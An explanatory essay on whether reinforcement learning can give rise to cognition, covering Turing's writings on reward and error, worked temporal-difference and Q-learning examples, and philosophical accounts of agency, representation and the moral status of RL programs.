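# Can a reinforcement learning algorithm give rise to cognition, or must the brain's imperfections be reproduced?

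## What the question asks, and how reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number the system receives at each step. Engineers use RL to train programs that play board games, control robots and answer questions in ordinary language. Psychologists and neuroscientists use much the same mathematics to describe how animals learn from food and pain. Cognition is the set of processes by which a system perceives, remembers, learns, reasons and decides. People define it differently, which accounts for part of the dispute over RL.

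People who ask whether reinforcement learning can give rise to cognition tend to have one of two doubts. Some doubt that accumulating a numerical reward could ever amount to thinking. Others suspect that brains think partly because of what an engineer would consider flaws: nerve cells fire unreliably, memories fade, energy is scarce, and the body can die. If the second group is right, a machine without these imperfections lacks something that cognition needs, and its builders would have to reproduce them.

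Between 1947 and 1950, decades before RL became its own field, Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose 1936 work founded the theory of computation, wrote about learning from reward and the role of error in intelligence.

### Turing on reward and error

Turing wrote his report "Intelligent Machinery" in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London. Copeland (2004) writes in *The Essential Turing* that the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, had given Turing a year's leave to find out how far a machine could do the work of the higher parts of the brain, and in particular whether one could learn by experience. Darwin thought the result was a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it. Copeland considers it the first manifesto of artificial intelligence.

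One machine in the report starts with much of its table of instructions blank. When the table has no entry for a situation, the machine picks an action at random and enters it provisionally. A pain signal from the trainer cancels the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) put the same principle in terms of probability, writing that whatever shortly preceded a punishment becomes less likely to happen again, and whatever led up to a reward becomes more likely. He had taught a simple machine "a few things" this way, but he thought his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

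Turing's remarks on error come from a lecture he gave a year before the report, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), which Copeland reprints. He was answering an objection from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into the provable and the unprovable, so a machine built for the job must fail to answer in some cases. According to the objection, a human mathematician would keep looking for new methods of proof and eventually reach a decision. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, because mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, and people forgive those blunders. If the machine may also give a wrong answer now and then, the theorem no longer distinguishes it from the human. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

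The argument around the sentence supports only the claim that Turing's machine must be allowed to answer without a guarantee of being right. A machine with perfectly reliable parts and a perfect memory could do that, so the argument does not require building in the brain's defects, as the sentence alone seems to suggest. Three years later, Turing's 1950 paper distinguished two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designer intended. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine works exactly as designed but still produces a false statement, as any method of generalising from past cases sometimes will. The theorems concern errors of conclusion. Noise in a nerve cell, if it is an error at all, is closer to an error of functioning, and neither the lecture nor the 1950 paper makes such faults a condition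 of intelligence.

Turing did expect a learning machine to be fallible without anyone designing it to be. He pointed out that learned processes never give complete certainty of result, because if they did, they could not be unlearned. He also thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine, and illustrated why with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A systematic search starts at 51 and works upward until it reaches 81. A random search may take more or fewer tries, but it need not keep track of the numbers it has tried. Turing judged random search better for learning, because many different forms of behaviour would satisfy the teacher.

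### Reinforcement learning step by step

The philosopher Julia Haas points out in *Reinforcement learning* that the term covers a problem (how to improve behaviour by interacting with an environment), a research programme, and the algorithms designed to solve the problem. The question about cognition concerns the algorithms.

Every RL algorithm works inside the same loop. The learner, or agent, receives an observation from its environment, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the picture from a camera, and chooses an action. The environment changes, partly because of that action, and the agent receives a reward and a new observation. The rule that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy, and the agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

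More reward means more in total, over a long stretch of time, and the quantity that most algorithms aim to maximise is the return:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps after r₁ counts for about a third of its full value.

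The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it by continuing to follow its policy. Reward and value often differ. In Haas's example of making coffee, drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has a high value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. Values let an agent act sensibly during long periods without reward.

An agent has to learn its values from experience. It could wait until a game or a journey is over, add up the rewards and then correct its estimates. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, presents another method as the most central and novel idea in RL. The agent corrects each estimate at the next step, using its own later estimate as the standard. Haas explains the idea with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday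 at 90 per cent, and on Tuesday at 60 per cent. The forecaster can tell on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday, that Monday's figure was probably too high.

In symbols, let s be the situation the agent is leaving, s' the one it enters, r the reward it collects on the way, and V the current estimate of value. The agent first computes an error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

It then moves the old estimate a fraction α (alpha, the learning rate) of the way towards correcting that error:

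V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a warehouse robot leaves a corridor with an estimated value of 0, picks up a parcel worth 1 point, and enters an aisle with an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 5.5. The corridor's new value is 0 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55. If the robot keeps repeating the trip and nothing else changes, the corridor's value rises towards 5.5 in smaller and smaller steps.

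The quantity δ is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it got, counting both the reward it just received and its updated forecast of future reward. Neuroscientists later found a close match to δ in the firing of dopamine cells. The 5 in the example is itself only an estimate, and may be badly wrong early in training. The agent uses one guess to improve another, and the rewards it actually collects keep these guesses tied to the world.

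Many algorithms turn values into behaviour by storing a separate value for each action in each situation and usually picking the action with the highest one. An agent that always did so could settle on the first tolerable option it found and never discover a better one, so designers make it try other actions from time to time, often at random. This exploration lowers its reward in the short run but provides information, and there is no general solution for how much an agent should explore.

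The methods described so far are model-free: the agent acts on stored values or a stored policy and cannot predict what would happen if it did something new. A model-based agent also learns, or receives from its designer, a model of how the environment responds, and uses it to predict and compare the results of several actions before acting. If someone blocks the robot's usual aisle, a model-free robot must run into the obstacle and then correct its stored values gradually, working backwards from the obstacle. A model-based robot that learns of the blockage can work out a detour at once. Model-based learning looks more like what people ordinarily call thinking, but behaviour alone can mislead us about whether an agent is planning. In a simple board game, a model-free learner with well-trained values will set traps several moves deep without looking ahead.

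A table with one entry per situation is impractical for large problems, since backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, a large adjustable formula that takes an observation and outputs values or actions. Each correction changes the network's weights, so what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

Turing pointed out that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. He remarked that a child who had to learn a poem this way, with a blow for each wrong guess, would end up very sore. He wanted to add "unemotional" channels, such as orders in a symbolic language. In modern RL, the agent gets most of its information from observations, and the reward only indicates how well it is using that information. The claim that reward is enough to produce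 intelligence in general is therefore a claim about reward in a rich environment.

### Three things that might be cognitive

"An RL algorithm" can mean a few lines of code, the system that code produces after long training, or that trained system acting in its environment. A good argument about one of these may not apply to another.

The learning rule in the example above consists of two short equations. It is the same whether the agent is learning backgammon or learning to fetch parcels, and it does not represent or reason about a board or a warehouse. On a very generous definition of cognition, correcting an estimate might already qualify, since learning is a cognitive process. Most people who dismiss RL as mere arithmetic are thinking of the rule, and they have a point about it. How such rules relate to human cognition is still poorly understood. UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and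 Reinforcement Learning Symposium* lists that relation among the foundational commitments of RL that "remain underexamined".

The trained policy is a better candidate. After training, an engineer can switch off the learning rule and the policy will go on playing or driving. If the system has come to recognise objects, keep track of the past or plan, the machinery for it is in the policy, usually spread over the weights of a network. No one wrote that machinery by hand, and Turing predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be very largely ignorant of what went on inside it. The phrase "give rise to" fits this case well, because a rule with no cognition of its own might produce a policy that has some, just as natural selection produced thinking animals without thinking itself. Finding out whether any rule has done so requires inspecting the policy, since the simplicity of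 the rule does not settle the question.

The whole agent consists of the policy and whatever memory, sensors and limbs it uses, and it acts in an environment that responds to its actions. The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convention. RL researchers count everything that the agent interacts with and cannot change at will as environment, and Haas notes that this often includes parts of the agent's own body. By that convention, an animal's empty stomach is part of its environment. The environment can also serve as part of the agent's memory. In a talk at the UMass Amherst symposium, John D. Martin presented experiments in which agents needed less internal memory to learn a good policy when they moved among spatial traces, like footprints in snow.

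The whole agent also needs a source of rewards. In engineering, a designer writes a reward function that expresses what the designer wants, but animals have no such designer. Haas reports an argument by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield that nothing outside an animal supplies its rewards; the taste of an apple is a sensory observation like any other, and the animal itself must evaluate it as good or bad. How brains do this is unsettled. Evolved mechanisms for food and water may explain part of it, and goals that people set for themselves, such as finishing a degree, may explain more.

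The distinction matters when asking whether the brain's imperfections must be reproduced, because different imperfections apply to different candidates. Noise can enter the learning rule or the policy. Only a whole agent can die, so an argument that cognition needs a mortal body is not a reason to change the learning rule.

### Which imperfections, and what they would be needed for

A biological imperfection is any feature of brains that looks like a defect to an engineer. The term covers features with very different histories.

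Some of the brain's imperfections are accidents of evolution. In the vertebrate eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which produces a blind spot. In the octopus eye, the fibres run behind these cells, so there is no blind spot. Cognition probably does not depend on having one.

Other imperfections are by-products of limited resources. Nerve tissue uses a lot of energy and the skull has limited room, so a brain cannot store everything or think about every decision for as long as would be useful. This may be why working memory is small, so that a person can hold only a few items in mind at once. Resource rationality is the view that many apparently irrational human errors come from making the best use of limited time, memory and energy. On this view, a system with more of these resources would not have the same defects, and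 might work just as well without them.

Other features look like defects but are useful. Forgetting is plausibly one of them, and the update rule above already includes a form of it. With α fixed at 0.1, each update keeps nine-tenths of the old estimate, so the influence of any single experience falls to about an eighth of its original size after twenty further updates. A designer could instead shrink α steadily so that every experience counts equally. That would produce better estimates in a world that never changes, but in a changing world the agent would keep relying on outdated information.

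Forgetting and noise in brains could each still belong under any of these headings, and forgetting could belong under different ones for different kinds of memory. Finding out which takes an experiment or a good model, because looking at the defect itself isn't enough.

A feature can be useful without being necessary. A single noiseless system with cognition would refute the claim that cognition needs noise. The claim that cognition benefits from noise requires only that some systems do better with noise than without it, which a comparison can show. If a network learns faster when noise is added, that is evidence of a benefit, but the noise wasn't necessary for learning, since the network was already learning more slowly without it. Turing's number puzzle is similar, because the systematic search also finds the answer, 81.

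Claims that cognition requires a particular biological feature face another difficulty, because something else may be able to do the same job. An RL agent needs some way to try new actions, and a random number generator in the software can supply it while every transistor works perfectly. Turing made a similar argument against the objection that a digital machine cannot imitate the nervous system because the nervous system is continuous. He imagined a digital computer imitating a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine whose answers are slightly inexact. Asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among figures from 3.12 to 3.16, with 3.14 the most probable, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The computer reproduces the pattern of the inexactness without its physical cause. This substitute should satisfy someone who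 believes that noise matters for what it does, but it won't persuade someone who believes that cognition depends on living material, since they think the physical cause is essential.

How much of the brain's imperfection must be reproduced also depends on the kind of cognition wanted. Human-like cognition includes human patterns of error, so a model of human memory that never forgot anything would be a bad model, however well it performed. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator puts written questions to a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Perfectly accurate arithmetic would give the machine away, and Turing's answer was that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. Those mistakes would make the machine seem more human, but they wouldn't improve its ability to add or show that addition requires error.

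Cognition in general does not have to resemble human cognition, so showing that it requires an imperfection means showing that perceiving, remembering or deciding would be impossible without it. This is a much stronger claim than one about human cognition alone, because it would have to hold for octopuses and machines as well as people. Evidence that a noisy or forgetful network behaves more like a human volunteer is not directly relevant to it.

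### Cognition and consciousness

Cognition concerns the processes by which a system perceives, remembers, learns, reasons and decides, which is a separate matter from consciousness, or whether it feels like anything to be that system. Showing that an RL agent plans would therefore not settle whether it feels anything. Nor would an argument that feeling requires a living body settle whether planning requires one. The RL terms "reward" and "punishment" can blur this distinction because they suggest pleasure and pain. Turing said that his definitions of the two signals "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine", and the same holds for r in the equations above, which is a number. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson declared that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme,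 this standard would leave each of us unable to say that anyone else thinks. He granted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but did not believe it had to be solved before one could say whether machines think. Some RL researchers do address feeling directly. Philip Thomas, for example, gave a talk at the UMass Amherst symposium on how one might design AI systems if they had experiences such as pain. He assumed such experiences and did not derive them from the presence of a reward signal.

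## Conceptual arguments: when a reinforcement learner counts as cognitive

Because people define cognition differently, philosophers have proposed conditions that a system either meets or fails. Many of these are conditions for agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, rather than cognition. Fred Dretske connected the two by defining an action as behaviour governed by a thought. If he was right, any system that acts also thinks, at least a little.

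### Three tests

The easiest test to apply is flexible behaviour. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which a system must choose actions that serve some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes so that its performance holds up or improves. A thermostat fails because, if someone rewired its heating signal to turn on the air conditioning, it would keep sending the signal as the room got colder. A robotic gripper passes if it learns to compensate when one of its fingers responds poorly. The paper treats the result as a matter of degree, since one system may record only correlations between actions and outcomes while another can work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

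Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that cognition works on representations with non-derived content, meaning content that does not depend on someone else's interpretation. A red line on a road map stands for a motorway only because mapmakers and drivers treat it that way, but a driver's memory of the motorway represents it without anyone having to interpret the memory. A system meets this condition if some of its internal states would stand for something even if nobody interpreted them. The condition is hard to apply to a machine without a further theory of how a state could acquire such content.

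Dretske had a theory of that kind, and it relies on learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for an output to be an action:

1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one while exploring, finds it tasty, and gradually learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. It would not have learned this if the state had no connection with red pellets. On Dretske's view, the state now represents red pellets because the bird uses it as an indicator of them, and he was willing to say that the bird believes there are red pellets in front of it. So if his theory of content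 is correct, a system that passes his test also passes the content test.

Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. One answer is that very simple things would otherwise qualify. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperature and switches on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discussed, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something in it must track the season. Butlin admits that a full justification needs more than this. Räz's *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (2016) offers one based on ownership. An agent must control what it does, and a mechanism becomes the agent's own only when the agent acquires it by trying things and seeing how the world responds.

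Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence must be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks. RL systems are a good reason to reject the argument, because engineers write the learning rule but not what the system learns with it.

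### Butlin on reinforcement learners as minimal agents

Butlin accepts that learning matters but thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct answer after each attempt and adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to that answer. After training, a certain pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training preserved that causal connection because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything. It performs a function, but so does a heart, which is not considered an agent.

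To find what is missing, Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, an RL system that reached human-level performance on Atari video games using only the screen pixels and the score. AlexNet is trained with the right answer for each picture, and its own answers have no effect on which picture comes next. DQN gets only changes in the score, which don't show what the best move would have been, and every move it makes affects the next screen. It therefore has to learn which moves lead to screens where it can score, including moves that earn nothing themselves.

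DQN does this with a method called Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. The error it corrects is the reward prediction error with action values in place of situation values:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a′ is the action with the highest estimated value in the new situation. Suppose a maze has a fork where turning left earns 1 point and ends the run. Turning right earns nothing but leads to a junction one step from the exit, and reaching the exit earns 10 points. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first time the learner reaches the exit by chance, the value of the last step rises from 0 to 5. The next time it turns right at the fork, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of turning right rises to 2.25. The value of turning left can never exceed 1, so the learner now prefers to turn right, even though that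 turn earns nothing immediately, because it leads towards the exit.

Butlin bases his definition of agency on this sort of behaviour, which is instrumental. An entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and work to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

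Several kinds of RL meet the definition in different ways. Q-learning passes credit backwards from the exit to the fork. R-Max, a model-based algorithm, keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each situation, then looks a set number of steps ahead and picks the first action of the best sequence. Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that followed each action over many complete runs. It never represents where an action leads, but Butlin thinks it still meets the definition because the totals depend on where the action leads.

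Other systems that RL researchers study do not qualify. A planner that receives a finished model from its programmer has learned nothing. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best is usually not an agent, because pulling one lever does not change the situation it faces next. A robot programmed with a route through one maze behaves instrumentally without having learned to.

On this definition, whether a system is an agent depends on its history, and Butlin accepts the consequences. RL systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. They remain agents after engineers switch the learning off, since the same history still explains their outputs. But a network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves is not an agent, even if it plays identically. "Swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would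 not be an agent at first either.

These verdicts may be right about agency, but they make the definition a poor test of cognition. If the copy happened to end up with exactly the same weights as DQN, both networks would process every screen the same way, so neither could have more cognition than the other. Butlin's best argument for looking at history is that accounts based on reasoning in the moment have trouble separating DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. Someone interested only in cognition could reply that perhaps an account shouldn't separate the two so sharply.

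A machine's history helps to explain what it means for it to have a goal. According to a mainstream theory in the philosophy of biology, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts were selected for doing so. Butlin extends this to learning. He argues that training gives the weights of AlexNet, an image classifier, a function, but that RL gives a whole system a goal because it shapes the system's sequences of behaviour according to the reward they bring. He does not mean that the system has a goal in mind, as a person might. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws the line elsewhere. It equates being goal-directed with having a preference, and counts a classifier as having one if it artificially puts twice as much weight on one class as on another. AlexNet could acquire that kind of preference without any RL.

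### Searching ahead and acting for reasons

A Q-learner at a fork stores a higher value for turning right than for turning left, but no record of why. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that use a model to search ahead are capable of more than minimal agency, and that we may reasonably say they act for reasons.

In the maze, a model-based agent represents that turning right leads to the junction and that one more step leads to the exit, where there are 10 points. Given its goal, these facts count in favour of turning right. The agent turns right because it represents them, and if it learned that someone had walled up the exit, it would turn left on the next run. The facts therefore fit a fairly standard description of a reason, as a consideration that counts in favour of an action and on the basis of which one acts.

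Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is only what psychologists call goal-directed control, which corresponds to model-based choice, while habit corresponds to model-free choice. Philosophers usually also require that reasons belong to the agent as beliefs and desires do. Otherwise, the calculations a person's motor system makes while reaching for a cup might count as acting for reasons, even though the person can neither reflect on nor experience those calculations.

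Dung therefore requires beliefs. To compare animals and machines, he adopts an account in which a believer's information is separate from its motivation, can combine freely with other information, has some internal structure, and changes in light of new evidence. He thinks some present or near-future model-based RL systems could conceivably meet these conditions. But he also suggests that to own its reasons, a system may have to represent them as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a system could own a reason in a less sophisticated way.

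Requiring reflection is too strict a test for cognition in general, even if it belongs in a theory of intentional action. Dung's examples of beings that meet his standard for intentionality are humans and "perhaps intelligent animals". A bird that remembers where it hid its food and chooses which store to visit is doing something cognitive, even if it never considers whether its reasons are good. Butlin's weaker notion is more useful here because it identifies a real difference between two ways of choosing.

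Other recent accounts hold that agency itself requires the use of a model, which excludes the Q-learner. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes model-based deliberation as a widely accepted hallmark of genuine agency in philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and AI. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property as an ability to model the counterfactual outcomes of one's actions. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require action that rests on beliefs and desires and follows coherently from a world model. Everyone in this dispute can agree about how the Q-learner works, so an experiment on it would not settle the disagreement.

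One can also argue, by analogy with people, that model-free agents can have intent. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow deliberation. Because humans do both, until recently nobody had to decide which one intent requires. The question arises with RL because a typical model-free agent only looks up the action its policy gives, without deliberating. A driver who brakes at a red light out of habit still means to stop. If habitual braking can be intentional, a lack of deliberation does not by itself rule out intent in a machine.

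The weakness of this argument is that the driver can also deliberate. She could notice that the traffic light is broken and decide to go through, and her habit may count as intentional partly because she can override it. A purely model-free agent cannot deliberate, so it cannot override its habits in this way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a formal definition of intention and uses it to infer what RL agents and language models intend from their behaviour. This makes intent measurable in systems of any design, but it cannot show that two systems with the same intent reached it by the same kind of process.

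### Dung's five dimensions

Dung proposes scoring a system on five dimensions instead of looking for one boundary. He allows that a system may be ahead on some dimensions and behind on others.

A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many situations and returns to them after a disturbance. Following Dennett, Dung attributes a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict or understand its behaviour, which covers bacteria and chess programs but not pocket calculators. Autonomy is the ability to act without being prompted and, at higher levels, to rely more on learning than on what a designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human intermediary. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, a condition Dung takes from Butlin, and it increases with how far ahead a system can plan. Intentionality is acting for reasons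 in the demanding sense.

This approach describes an RL agent that plays video games along several dimensions instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The agent pursues goals, acts without prompting, and plans at least minimally. Its efficacy is low because its world is virtual, and it probably lacks intentionality. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, would add a dimension for coherence, meaning mechanisms that stop one of a system's outputs from undermining the goal of another.

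The profile is informative about agency, but not all of its dimensions bear on cognition. Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has diminished agency because they lack efficacy, but this is no reason to conclude that the person thinks less.

### What the states of an RL system represent

These systems pass the content test only if their internal states represent something. Radical enactivists, such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, deny that skilled action needs representations. Their example is someone chasing and grasping a leaf in the wind. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) uses RL to argue the opposite.

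They think the enactivists have the wrong sort of representation in mind. Much of the debate descends from 1950s experiments on cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark moving dots and became known as fly detectors. If a representation must be like a fly detector, something in the outside world has to trigger it, and its accuracy depends on what is there. The states that RL uses to control action work differently. A value estimate stands for the reward the agent can expect in future. A forward model, which predicts what will follow an action, stands for situations that have not happened and may never happen. Nothing outside the agent can trigger either one the way a fly triggers the frog's cell.

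Rusanen and colleagues add that these states do not have to describe the world faithfully, because their function is to find opportunities for successful action. Some RL systems have hidden states that can represent the environment in whatever way helps maximise reward. Reward also varies with the organism. Sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey but not for a cat, and neither animal is mistaken.

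This is a good answer to the enactivists on whether a theory of action can use representations, but it is less clear that it meets Adams and Aizawa's condition. According to the paper, the formal specification of the algorithm fixes the content of its states, and the "environment" that a forward model represents is a synthetic one inside that specification. This seems to be derived content, since people wrote the specification. Rusanen and colleagues concede that philosophy still lacks an appropriate account of such representations.

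Combining their argument with Dretske's makes a better case for non-derived content. The learner in the maze arrived at a value of 2.25 for turning right by trying that turn and registering what followed. If someone blocked the exit overnight, that value would be too high, and the learner would do worse by relying on it, whether or not anyone ever looked at the table. A state that can be wrong in a way that affects the system using it plausibly has content of its own. This conclusion depends on a theory of how learning can give a state its content, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

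### Whose goal is it?

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the learner has no goal of its own, because a designer chose the reward and the learner is an elaborate tool for achieving the designer's goal. The mathematics of RL partly supports this objection. Rusanen and colleagues explain that the reward function is, in a technical sense, external to the agent, which can influence its rewards only through its actions. If the agent could rewrite the function, it could treat any outcome as maximally rewarding and would not need to learn anything.

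Räz answers by looking at what control the designer gives up. He discusses projective simulation, a simple RL model. It is a network in which each observation starts a random walk that ends in an output, and reward makes successful paths more likely. In one task, an attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves along a line, and the model must move to the same point to block it. The model starts with no information about what the arrows mean. The designer decides that blocking earns a reward, but the model learns its response to each arrow from its own experience, so control over that response passes from the designer to the model. If the attacker used the left arrow to announce a move to the right, the same model would learn to go right. Räz also notes that this sort of control does not depend on real chance, because the model's random steps could run equally well in a deterministic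 world.

Animals did not choose their basic rewards either. Evolution made food attractive to a hungry dog, but we still regard the search for food as the dog's own. So the origin of its reward can't disqualify an RL system from counting as cognitive, because the same rule would disqualify most animals.

The objection still has some merit. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, the freedom to find one's own way to a goal, from autonomy in ends, the ability to generate the goal. The Q-learner has only the first. Dung points out that cats acquire new preferences over their lives. A learner that can only get better at collecting a single reward supplied from outside cannot do this, which is a real limitation. But the limitation is on the system's goals, and a system can perceive, remember and work out what to do without acquiring new ones.

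### Frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them RL researchers at Google DeepMind, give a more general reason to doubt the verdicts so far. They use a definition by Xabier Barandiaran and others, under which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that judging whether a system has any of these properties requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

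The boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick could be drawn at the hand or at the tip of the stick. In an RL system, the boundary could include the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network, and this choice can change quantities such as the best policy. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes in the model. Goals are even easier to attribute. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees behaves as it would if 20 degrees were its goal, and a rock rolling downhill behaves as if that were its goal. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that always returns zero, so an observer cannot identify a system's goals from its behaviour alone.

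Whether a system is adaptive depends on what one counts as a change. A trained policy acts differently in different situations but always does the same thing in the same situation, so it can look either adaptive or rigid. This explains why the literature disagrees about thermostats, even though both sides describe the device correctly. Abel and colleagues use a thermostat to illustrate their four properties because it responds to temperature in pursuit of a goal, whereas Miehling and colleagues exclude it because its way of responding never changes.

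If the argument is sound, a yes or no to "is this system an agent?" is incomplete without a frame of reference, just as a speed is. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train might move at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 205 relative to the track. For a Q-learner, choosing a frame means specifying where the learner ends, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. The answer is then definite, so frame-dependence is no reason to think that agency is an illusion or that all verdicts are equally good.

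Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. They say it is unclear which principles for choosing frames are defensible, and suggest explanatory or predictive power as a candidate. Some choices already look better than others by that standard. For example, Butlin's appeal to history gives a principled reason to deny that the broken thermostat has a goal, because no learning process ever shaped its behaviour towards 20 degrees. But this appeal only narrows the choice of frame, because one still has to decide that learning is what matters.

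### A thermostat, a Q-learner and a planner

The table below applies the tests to specific systems. The thermostat switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another. The Q-learner has a table of action values for a simulated maze and is still learning. The planner works in the same maze, but like R-Max it learns where each action leads and searches ahead before it moves. Butlin gives the verdicts on instrumental value for Q-learning and R-Max, and Miehling and colleagues give the verdict that the thermostat fails to adapt. The other verdicts follow from applying each test as stated.

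| Test | Thermostat | Q-learner | Model-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts when its actions start to have different results | No | Yes, after repeated trials | Yes, once it has corrected its model |
| Has internal states with content of their own | No, if content has to come from learning | Yes, if learning can supply content | Yes, on the same condition |
| Learned its responses (Dretske) | No | Yes | Yes |
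| Learned to choose actions for what they lead to | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has intent, if habits can be intentional | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts and compares results before acting | No | No | Yes |
| Returns to or seeks out certain states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starts its own behaviour and learns about its world | Starts, but does not learn | Yes | Yes |
| Affects the physical world without help | Yes | No | No |
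| Reflects on its reasons | No | No | No |
| Generates its own ultimate goals | No | No | No |
| Is an agent in every frame of reference | No | No | No |

The thermostat does best on the tests that have least to do with thinking. It does better than both maze-runners on the test of affecting the physical world because it is connected to a boiler.

A Q-learner differs from a thermostat in that it learns, and a planner can also consider an action without taking it. If cognition is defined broadly to include learning and deciding, the Q-learner already has a small amount. The boundary belongs at the planner if cognition must include reasoning, which seems closer to what most people have in mind when they doubt that accumulating reward could amount to thought. The planner is also an RL system, so on either definition that doubt is mistaken about RL as a whole. A model-free learning rule might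 also train a network that searches ahead internally, and classifying that network by its learning algorithm would wrongly exclude it from the planners.

None of the tests explicitly requires noise, forgetting or scarce energy. People who believe that cognition needs the brain's imperfections must therefore show that at least one test implicitly depends on them, or argue that the list is incomplete, as proponents of theories that tie cognition to life do.

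### What the label does not settle

Classifying an RL system as an agent, or even as cognitive, does not settle whether it can be blamed for what it does. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada asks whether a system with an RL architecture could be genuinely responsible for its actions, so that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate. Even if a planner acts for reasons in Butlin's sense, it may not deserve any of these.

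Whether a system has moral status, meaning that it can be wronged and its interests count, is a further question. Brian Tomasik discusses it in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, using a simulated rectangle that is one of the examples in a machine-learning software library. He describes the rectangle as a small creature that a scientist has put in a box with a pole balanced on top. The scientist punishes the creature slightly whenever the pole tilts, and when the pole falls too far, punishes it far more than all the earlier times combined. This would be an outrage if the creature were an animal. In the simulation, the reward is 0 when the pole is nearly upright and the box is near the centre, −1,000 when the pole tips too far or the box strays out of bounds, and −1 the rest of the time.

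Tomasik thinks present RL programs have some moral weight, though less than insects, mainly because RL algorithms closely match reward learning in animal brains. He also worries that industry and research may run so many of these programs that even a tiny weight for each would add up.

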